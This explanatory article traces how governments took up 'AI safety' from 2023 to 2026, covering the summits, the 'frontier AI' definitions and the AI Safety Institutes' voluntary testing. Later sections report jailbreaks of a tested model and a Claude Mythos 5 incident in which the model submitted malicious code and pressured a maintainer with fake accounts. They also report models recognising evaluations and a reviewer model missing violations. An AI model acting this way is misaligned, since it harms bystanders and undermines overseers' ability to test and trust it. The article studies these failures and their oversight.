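# Governments adopt "AI safety", 2023–2024: the Bletchley and Seoul summits, the AI Safety Institutes and "frontier AI safety"

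## How "AI safety" became a government term in 2023

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. Until 2023, the phrase was used mainly by researchers. Governments adopted it that year, and by the end of 2024 they had held summits on AI safety, set up testing institutes, secured pledges from companies and commissioned an international scientific report. Officials mostly used the phrase in a narrower sense, to mean preventing severe harm from the most capable models, for which they adopted the term "frontier AI".

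Researchers had used "AI safety" for several different worries. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, 2016) covered accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because it hasn't been told to avoid doing so. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2018) covered misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Others worked on alignment, the problem of making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Some of them, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), feared that a badly aligned system much more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. People who studied biased or intrusive AI usually called their subject AI ethics, and the two groups often disagreed about which problems deserved attention.

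### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the British government's first big response aimed at economic growth. On 24 April 2023 it announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. A foundation model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks, like the one ChatGPT runs on. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the Taskforce would build "sovereign" national capability, spread the technology through the economy, and spend the money on infrastructure and public-service procurement. Officials expected the first pilots in public services within six months. The announcement did mention safety, usually in the phrase "safe and reliable", but mainly as a way to make the public and businesses trust the technology enough to use it.

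The tone changed within five weeks. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". Six days later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the prize-winning AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. Sunak shared the statement online. He was now discussing human extinction with broadcasters, partly because the companies building the technology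 had warned of it, and STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* quotes him as wanting people "to be reassured" that the government was looking at the matter.

### The Taskforce changes its name

On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the Taskforce's chair. He had recently published a newspaper essay about "God-like AI", and agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research a key focus for the coming months, ahead of a global summit that Britain would host in the autumn. The announcement also included a promise by AI companies to give the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models, which no law required them to do.

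On 7 September, the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. The new name shifted the emphasis from a kind of technology Britain wanted more of to the most advanced form of that technology and its possible dangers. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave two examples: a system approaching human skill at writing software could add to cyber threats, and one better at modelling biology could add to biological threats. Hogarth wrote that somebody neutral had to test for such dangers, or companies would be "marking their own homework".

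The report also promised an advisory board of AI scientists and intelligence officials, partnerships with outside testing groups, and computing resources like those inside the companies. In June, Hogarth had found one frontier AI researcher in the department, with three years' experience. After 11 weeks the team had more than 50 years of collective experience, and Hogarth planned to enlarge it by another order of magnitude. By 30 October, when Hogarth (2023) reported again, the total had reached 150 years and there were 11 partner organisations. Total years of experience is an odd measure of a testing body because it doesn't show what the staff can detect, but it does show how little expertise the state started with.

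Progress on model access was slower. In September Hogarth wrote that companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access", but at the end of October the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) was still working with them to secure it. For the summit, its researchers were preparing demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. These topics covered more than the cyber and biological examples given in September, and much more than "safe and reliable" in April.

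On 19 September, ministers still expected the Taskforce's teams to deliver uses of frontier models in the public sector (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). This work and the Taskforce's safety work were not separated until November, when a new AI Safety Institute took over the research and testing, and the department took back the work of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British capability (Markson, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, 2023). In seven months, a body set up to help Britain build and use AI had become one that examined other people's AI for danger.

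### Who supplied the word "frontier"

The phrase "frontier AI" was in use as early as 2018, according to Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's essay *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024). It became a policy term in July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed rules for "highly capable foundation models" that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Its examples of such capabilities were helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, mounting very damaging cyberattacks, spreading tailored disinformation and evading human control by deception. The paper's 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers.

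Two other uses of the term followed before August. The White House published voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, several limited to models more powerful than any then released. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An online forum post from that period, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, advised people who brief governments that industry "seems to have converged on this term", and that using it might make them look sympathetic to industry.

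Britain adopted the term in September, apparently from the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. Ministers told Parliament that the renamed Taskforce would look at systems that could pose significant risks "to public safety and global security". The paper had used the same phrase to describe severe risks. Three of its authors also helped the government directly. Jade Leung, one of the lead authors, left OpenAI for the Taskforce that autumn, Divya Siddarth joined it on secondment from a non-profit, and Sara Hooker reviewed the government's pre-summit discussion paper. The small number of people working on the subject could explain this overlap, but company staff still helped to write the vocabulary that governments then used to describe the companies.

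The meaning of "frontier AI" changed between July and October 2023. The July paper defined a frontier model as one that might be dangerous, and said that no deployed model yet appeared to have such dangerous capabilities, so the category consisted mostly of future models. In October the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper and not official policy, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition included the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, which millions of people were already using. Some of the July paper's authors had preferred a definition of this kind, because a regulator can decide whether the rules apply to a model without first judging how dangerous it is.

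The discussion paper is also the best guide to which risks the term covered. It sorts them into societal harms (a degraded information environment, lost jobs, bias), misuse (weapons science, cyberattacks, disinformation) and loss of control. Whether a risk was included depended more on the kind of model than on the kind of harm. Bias was included if a general-purpose model produced it, but not if it came from a tool built only for hiring. Powerful specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, were also excluded.

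### Three ways to draw the line

A legal duty needs a definition that companies can check, whereas a discussion paper can use a looser phrase such as "today's most advanced". On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the federal government on their training plans and safety tests. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* sets out the order's two definitions. One was based on what a model could do, for instance whether it made chemical or biological weapons much easier for non-experts to produce. The other, which applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own rule, was based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Developers had to report if training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.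 Anderljung and colleagues had offered 10²⁶ as an example in July.

The European Union set a threshold ten times lower than the American one. Under its AI Act, which became law in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its test results, number of users and other criteria, whereas the American stopgap relied on the number of operations alone for general-purpose models.

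The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model for most of 2023, was trained with roughly 2×10²⁵ operations. A general-purpose model trained with 5×10²⁵ operations would use about 2.5 times as much compute.

| Rule | In 2023 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British relative test | Frontier, very probably: more compute than GPT-4 | The 2023 model: no. A new model with the same budget: only if its abilities match the leaders' |
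| US executive order (10²⁶) | Half the threshold, so no report on compute grounds | No classification: President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (10²⁵) | Not yet law | Five times the threshold: presumed systemic risk |

Under the British definition, a model can stop counting as "frontier" without changing, because its rivals improve. (This assumes "today" means the current date. If it means October 2023, many cheap models now qualify.) The numerical tests have the opposite weakness, because their thresholds stay fixed while algorithms improve. The UK government cited research suggesting that better algorithms roughly halve the compute needed for a given result each year. If that rate held for three years, a model trained with 5×10²⁵ operations in late 2026, half the American threshold, would be as capable as a 2023 model trained with 4×10²⁶, four times the threshold.

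Compute thresholds have a precedent in the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", starting from 195 million theoretical operations per second. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recounts that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, and that adversaries got the computing power they needed anyway. Compute thresholds remain popular for good reasons. A developer knows how much compute a model will use before training starts, an inspector can verify the amount, and anyone who exceeds the threshold can probably afford to comply. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that falls by formula as algorithms improve.

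California's legislators tried other fixes. An early version of a 2024 bill, SB 1047, also covered any model expected to perform as well as a 10²⁶-operation model of 2024, which would have included newer models that reached that level with less computing. After protests from industry, the final version dropped this provision and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would have exempted more models as computing got cheaper. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In September 2025 he signed a lighter law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. SB 1047 had "frontier" in its title but regulated "covered models", whereas SB 53 defines "frontier model" in its text, again using a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their rules for managing catastrophic risk, which the law ties to a single incident causing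 more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The 5×10²⁵ model also falls below the 10²⁶ threshold, unless its developer uses more than another 5×10²⁵ operations for further training, which the law adds to the total.

### The quarrel over the word

Schneier and Sanders think the frontier metaphor is harmful. They write in Schneier on Security that the American frontier served as a "permission structure for imperialism and exploitation", letting settlers tell themselves the land was empty and take it. Calling AI a frontier casts its developers as pioneers in open territory, where there are no rules yet and growth harms nobody. They point to Kenyan workers who earned little more than a dollar an hour processing disturbing text for OpenAI, and to companies training models on copyrighted work when their legal right to do so is untested. They compare this to gold miners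 who trespassed on public land and still staked private claims there.

This is only half right as an account of what officials did with the word. The Biden order and the California law used the frontier category to put duties on the leading developers that other companies didn't face. But the essay's examples include a data labeller's wages and an author's copyright. Neither has anything to do with whether a model is the most capable in the world, so a policy organised around the frontier can leave them out without anyone deciding that they don't matter.

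Anderljung and colleagues base the argument for a separate category on three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, even to the developer; safeguards on a released model are hard to make robust; and nobody can withdraw a model's capabilities once they have spread. All three get worse as models become more capable. In 2023 only a few companies could afford to train the most capable models, so strict rules could apply only to them. Anderljung and colleagues wanted frontier rules to complement urgent action on existing systems, and they acknowledged that regulators who depend on companies for expertise may end up serving those companies.

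They also saw that the plan depended on training staying expensive. They wrote that if millions of people could one day build such models, governments might do better to regulate how people use them and prepare defences.

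## What the summit declarations meant by "safety"

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) was the main text of the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed it on 1 November 2023. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, and New Zealand joined a year later. Getting the United States and China to agree to the same text was probably the summit's main diplomatic achievement, and it helps explain why the wording is so loose.

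### A broad sense and a narrow one

The opening paragraph uses "safe" in the broad sense. The governments affirmed that AI should be "safe, in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". Taken literally, this makes a hiring tool that rejects qualified women unsafe, because nobody would call it trustworthy. The next two paragraphs mention housing, jobs, schools, health care and the courts, then list matters that governments need to address, such as human rights, fairness, privacy and bias. "Safety" is also on that list, between regulation and human oversight. There it is one of about a dozen concerns, whereas in the opening paragraph it described good AI in general.

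The narrow sense of "safety" appears in the fourth paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration, on the "particular safety risks" that arise at the frontier of AI. The declaration takes its definition of frontier AI from the British discussion paper of October, but adds specialised systems with harmful capabilities, which that paper had left out. It attributes the risks to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase combines alignment, which concerns a system's aims, with control, which concerns whether people can still constrain it. Researchers usually treat these separately, and a badly aligned model can be easy to switch off.

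In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments said they were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about disinformation that frontier systems might amplify. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The words "extinction" and "existential" don't appear in the declaration, although both had featured in the debate in May 2023.

### What the governments resolved to do

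"Resolve" is the strongest verb in the Declaration, and it occurs four times. The governments resolved to:

- work together towards AI that is human-centric, trustworthy, responsible and safe, and cooperate on "the broad range of risks";
- step up their cooperation on frontier risks, in order to identify them, understand them and "as appropriate act";
- support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety;
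- keep up a global dialogue on AI and continue the research on frontier safety.

The Declaration never uses "shall", the word that usually binds states in treaties. Its other verbs, such as "affirm", "welcome", "recognise", "note" and "encourage", commit nobody. It qualifies its statements with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and twice allows for "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". It sets no budget and creates no body to check on progress, and the only date it gives is 2024, when the signatories hoped to meet again. A government could have kept all four resolutions by funding a few researchers and sending a minister to the next summit.

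The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration also demanded little of companies. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" to make those systems safe, for instance by testing them, and encouraged everyone involved to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. Developers still decided for themselves whether their plans were good enough.

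The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which Britain issued as the summit's chair, is more specific than the Declaration. It records what a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies "recognised" in a closing session the next day. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. China, India, Brazil and all the African countries that had backed the Declaration were absent. The participants accepted that frontier models needed rigorous assessment before and after release, and that governments had an "increasing role" in ensuring that people outside the companies did some of this work.

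This was a real step beyond the Declaration, which left evaluation mainly to developers. But the governments wrote only that they "will plan to" share results and work towards common testing methods. The statement gave no government a right to examine a model and didn't cover what should happen if a model did badly. Britain's new AI Safety Institute therefore started out testing models at the companies' invitation, with no legal power over them.

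The testing statement makes the vocabulary more confusing. It proposes tests against "critical national security, safety and societal risks", which makes safety one of three kinds of risk, but it also uses "safety testing" for the whole exercise. A test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks would therefore be a safety test for a national security risk.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

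Chinese has one everyday word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), complains that this causes trouble for engineers. Zhao, who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, borrows a rule of thumb from the researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security the harm its surroundings may do to it. A self-driving car is unsafe if its cameras and software perform poorly, even with no attacker, and insecure if somebody can tamper with it remotely.

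Safety and security problems can also overlap. In one of Zhao's examples, an attacker bypasses the check on a car's software updates and changes how sensitive its perception is, so a security failure makes the car unsafe. A Chinese review team that knows this only as an *anquan* problem may recheck its list of hazards without examining the update system. Zhao wants engineers to use a different word, *anbao*, for security, and opens the paper with Britain's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Both names have the same translation in ordinary technical Chinese.

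Zhao is writing about engineering documents and doesn't apply the argument to the Declaration, but it would apply there too. *Anquan* appears in the titles of China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law. China's generative AI rules, which took effect in August 2023, require services able to sway public opinion to pass an *anquan* assessment and prohibit providers from generating content that incites subversion of the state. A Chinese official could therefore endorse "AI safety" and take it to include control of political speech, without misreading the term.

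The frontier paragraph is probably still fairly clear in translation, because it names specific worries: misuse, cyberattacks, biotechnology and systems that people can't control. The broad pledges are easier to misunderstand, because they put "safe" beside "trustworthy" and "responsible" without giving examples of what would fail the test. English speakers weren't separating safety from security either. An attacker's misuse of a model would normally be a security matter, but the Bletchley Declaration put it under safety.

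### Present harms and future ones

The sharpest disagreement at the time was among English speakers. Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations sent Sunak an open letter coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data. They called the summit a missed opportunity and said it marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, people who were already being fired or refused loans because of algorithms.

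US Vice President Kamala Harris made a similar case in London on the day the Declaration came out. She took catastrophic risks seriously, but argued that existing harms could also be existential for the people suffering them. Her examples were an older patient who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm and a father imprisoned after a biased facial-recognition match. Harris said a definition of AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

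The organisers openly limited the summit to part of that spectrum. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain called the meeting to find next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI". In a briefing that September, officials had said they did not want to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, but that other international processes and national policies were better places to deal with them. This was reasonable, because the EU was finishing its AI Act and the Council of Europe was negotiating a convention on AI and human rights, while international work on the most capable models had barely begun.

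Both sides can find support in the Declaration. It covers present harms, mentioning bias, privacy and fairness, and the governments called these issues "critically important". They welcomed other people's efforts to address them, and one of their four resolutions covers the broad range of risks. But the only agenda in the text is for "frontier AI risk", and both promises of research are for frontier AI safety. The word "safety" appears twelve times. Eight of those concern the frontier, three concern AI in general, and one is part of the name "AI Safety Summits".

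So the critics were right about the agenda. Harris wanted discrimination to count as a safety problem, but the Declaration lists it separately, alongside safety. The organisers' defence holds only if the other bodies did their share, and the Declaration did not oblige them to.

### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

South Korea and Britain hosted the next meeting in May 2024 and called it the AI Seoul Summit, leaving "Safety" out of the name. Leaders representing the same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing statement adopted its declaration. The second paragraph, reproduced in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), places AI safety alongside innovation and inclusivity. Maeil Business Newspaper's *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit* describes this broader scope as the summit's biggest achievement,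 after a first meeting that had concentrated "squarely on AI safety".

Ministers met the following day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that 27 countries and the EU, but not China, signed their statement. Its passages on safety were more specific than Bletchley's, despite the longer list of goals. The Bletchley Declaration had referred to "issues of control", while the ministers in Seoul described a model that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission.

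The bigger change came at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), as published on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, "safe" is the fourth in a list of adjectives, after "human rights based", "human-centric" and "ethical". The word has the broad sense it had in the opening of the Bletchley Declaration, and the frontier agenda is no longer central. A note limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Those summits had not covered military AI either, though the Bletchley Declaration contains no such note.

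China signed the Paris summit's statement. Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and Britain refused, and counted 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union as signatories (other reports gave a total of 61). A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain had started the summits fifteen months earlier at Bletchley, and the United States had most of the leading AI companies. They apparently stayed out for different reasons, as Britain wanted more about severe threats and Vance wanted less about safety.

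India called its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. The organisers divided the work into seven themes, including "safe and trusted AI", skills, science and access to computing power. Safety was now one topic among several, much as it had been on the Bletchley Declaration's list of concerns.

The narrow sense returned that September, outside the summit series. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders and ministers, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Britain, the United States and China weren't on the original list. The leaders referred to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. They called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing", a much firmer phrase than anything agreed at Bletchley, but they asked companies to adopt it as part of their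 own safety protocols and didn't promise to pass laws requiring it. They also called for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and help verify compliance.

The table shows how closely the call resembles the texts of 2023 by counting "safety", "frontier" and "innovation" in the body of each text, including inside names and in "pro-innovation". It leaves out titles, headings, footnotes and lists of signatories, and does not count related words such as "safe" and "innovative".

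| Text | "safety" | "frontier" | "innovation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Safety-testing statement, November 2023 | 21 | 11 | 0 |
| Call for control, September 2026 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

One use of "frontier" in the testing statement refers to the frontier of knowledge. The call is about a quarter as long as the Declaration, so "safety" and "frontier" appear at about the same rate in both. The counts are small enough that one extra sentence could change the proportions, but the leaders of 2026 had clearly returned to the vocabulary of Bletchley.

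### The Manchester Compact

Britain followed on 30 November 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that he wanted the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The ambition wasn't new. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, had reported in September that Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the group to broker a global AI agreement. Now he had a list of what should be in it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

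1. **Control:** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. **Transparency:** developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent verification:** outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. **AI for good:** the public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

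Burnham relied on a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Their main judgment, which they introduced with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", was that AI systems may improve faster than people's means of overseeing and controlling them, and that serious harm could follow (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They were warning about what could happen if nothing changed, and gave no date or probability.

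The directors' reasoning starts with AI companies' increasing use of AI to build AI. According to the letter's figures, reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), AI led 26% of research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. As machines do more of the work, development may speed up while people lose track of what the systems are doing. The directors added that nobody has a method for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, which is known as the alignment problem.

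The growth at Anthropic is evidence that research is becoming automated, but not that oversight is failing. A test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is more relevant to oversight. When asked to review transcripts, the model missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see written-out reasoning. Developers who hope to use AI to supervise AI need reviewers that do much better. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, points out that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

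The guardrails mostly use the narrow sense of safety from 2023. The first restates in plain English the Declaration's "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which took up only half a sentence there. Misuse comes last, in the phrase about bad actors. Fairness, privacy and bias had their own paragraph at Bletchley but aren't among the guardrails, unless the hope that AI will be a force for good is read to include them.

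The Compact is still only a proposal. The institute is due to publish draft international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered to evaluate their models. His summit isn't until November 2027, and The Straits Times reports that he acknowledged the world can't wait that long to act.

He also has a harder group to persuade than Sunak did. The G20 normally works by consensus, and its members include Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa, none of which backed the Bletchley Declaration. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. But a White House official said in September that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan (2026) in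 *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. That might still allow independent verification, if existing institutes did it.

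## The AI Safety Institutes: what they tested and what they could not require

An AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a state body that studies and tests advanced AI. Britain launched its institute on 2 November 2023, the closing day of the Bletchley summit, by renaming the Frontier AI Taskforce and making it permanent. The United States announced its own the same week. By the following autumn, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with similar bodies.

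According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This is an unusual goal for a safety body, since a government can see a harm coming and still suffer it. The institute would test AI systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Its early tests would cover four areas:

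- dual-use capabilities, meaning skills that could help someone commit cybercrime, make weapons or run a disinformation campaign;
- societal impacts, including biased answers, discrimination, loss of privacy and psychological effects;
- system safety and security, mainly whether a determined user can break a model's safeguards;
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene.

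Ministers used an equally broad definition of AI safety, which covered understanding, preventing and mitigating deliberate or accidental harm from AI, whether physical, psychological, social or economic. Bias, which the Bletchley Declaration had listed separately, now counted as a safety issue.

The government also set firm limits on the institute. It was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and took no responsibility for release decisions. Its evaluations were not pass/fail tests, and developers decided how to respond to the results. The government would only "seek" access to models from companies. Yet the public announcement, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised the British people "peace of mind" and repeated Hogarth's line about developers marking their own homework.

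After a year the institute had evaluated 16 models. *Our First Year*, by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, described three methods. Automated benchmarks test a model with hundreds of questions to gauge its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a threat work through detailed scenarios with the model. In human uplift studies, researchers measure whether AI makes people such as novices or computing students better at a potentially harmful task. Uplift studies come closest to measuring what governments want to know, because a model can answer questions about toxins well and still be little use to an amateur. Ilott and Leung stressed that the results were not "government safety certificates", and that the institute kept some of them secret because they were sensitive.

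### Three institutes and a network

Araujo and colleagues treat the British, American and Japanese institutes as one family. The table gives their description as of October 2024.

| | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry |
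| Budget | £100 million until 2030 | $10 million for 2024/2025 | Unclear |
| Staff | Dozens of researchers | About a dozen | Unclear |
| Main work | Building and running tests | Guidelines, standards and some testing | Surveys and guidance, using other institutes' research |
| Regulatory powers | None | None | None |

The British budget figure is probably too low, because the government promised in the founding paper to repeat the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the need continued. Even £100 million spread evenly to 2030 would be roughly twice the American sum each year. The United States had the much smaller testing body, although it was home to most of the leading developers.

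The European Union's AI Office does work similar to that of the AI Safety Institutes, but it also enforces the AI Act, so it can require things of companies that the institutes could only request.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders agreed to link the institutes in an international network to make their tests compatible and share what they learned. The network's ten members first met in San Francisco that November. Kenya was the only African member, and China was not a member. The network had no power over companies either.

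### One test from agreement to result

In November 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models involved are long out of date, but the test shows how the testing system worked.

The joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet depended on voluntary agreements. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together, and in August the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on access to new models. Anthropic then gave both institutes the upgraded Sonnet before its release on 22 October. They tested its biological knowledge, cyber skills, software and AI development, and safeguards, and compared it with the earlier Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They published the results on 19 November.

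| Task | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | American | 32.5% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cyber tasks | British | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = the best human improvement) | American | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | British | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | British | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps mean very little. On the hacking challenges, the top model solved 14 of 40 (35%), just one more than the model that scored 32.5%. The general reasoning gap looks more substantial.

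The safeguard results were more worrying. Both institutes could routinely make the model give answers it should have withheld, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The American institute succeeded in most cases with jailbreaks that anyone could find online. The institutes had tested only particular versions of the safeguards, and other research had found the same weakness in rival models. Anthropic had released the model four weeks before the institutes published these results, and neither institute could have made the company wait.

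The institutes called their findings preliminary. They had worked with limited time and resources, and warned readers not to treat the results as a verdict on whether the model was safe.

### Testing by invitation

The institutes' obvious weakness was their reliance on voluntary access to models. In April 2024 Politico reported that several big developers still hadn't given the British institute their models before release, despite the promises of 2023. Araujo and colleagues argue that an institute has leverage because it is part of the state, and companies that refuse access may face stricter rules later. By the end of its first year the British institute had worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so leverage or goodwill had some effect. Ilott and Leung still welcomed a government plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they thought would give it more power and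 independence. In September 2026 companies were still giving access voluntarily.

Dependence on developers' goodwill adds to the risk of capture, in which officials end up serving the companies they check. An institute that embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model. Critics also feared that friendly cooperation would make governments less keen to pass laws. Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes publish more and leave regulation to other agencies. Separating out regulation helps somewhat, since companies gain less from capturing a body that grants no licences. But it also keeps the government's best technical staff away from binding decisions, and Araujo and colleagues also see a case for putting expertise and enforcement in one agency.

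The complaint that the institutes duplicate work seems weaker. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization already write technical standards, but they are slow, and Britain avoided much of the overlap by leaving standard-setting to a separate hub led by the Alan Turing Institute, its national institute for data science and AI. Ten institutes running similar tests may learn little more than three would, though a second team repeating a test might catch the first team's mistakes.

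### What a test can prove

A harder objection is that tests of behaviour can't support the safety claims people want to base on them. A model that hacks into a practice computer has the ability to do so, but a failed attempt shows only that it failed with the instructions, tools and time it was given, and someone with a better method may later get it to succeed. A claim that a model is safe covers every user and situation, which no finite set of tests can cover.

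Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in 2024 that developers can game benchmarks and that testing a model in isolation shows little about its effects in a hospital or a benefits office (Araujo and colleagues summarise their case).

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave with customers if the model suspects it is being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure doesn't show that the model behaved better as a result.

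In July 2026, during one of the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) records no real-world harm from the accident. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, uninvolved person, it attacked just as often. Asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so a tester who relied on questions alone would have been falsely reassured.

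Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether they were better behaved or better at recognizing tests.

The institutes' best defence, and a fair one, is that they never promised proof. The UK government wrote in 2023 that evaluations were an early warning system and might miss the limits of a model's capabilities. British researchers have also worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by several kinds of evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This defence doesn't cover a minister or company that cites a test as a reason not to worry.

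### From "safety" to "security"

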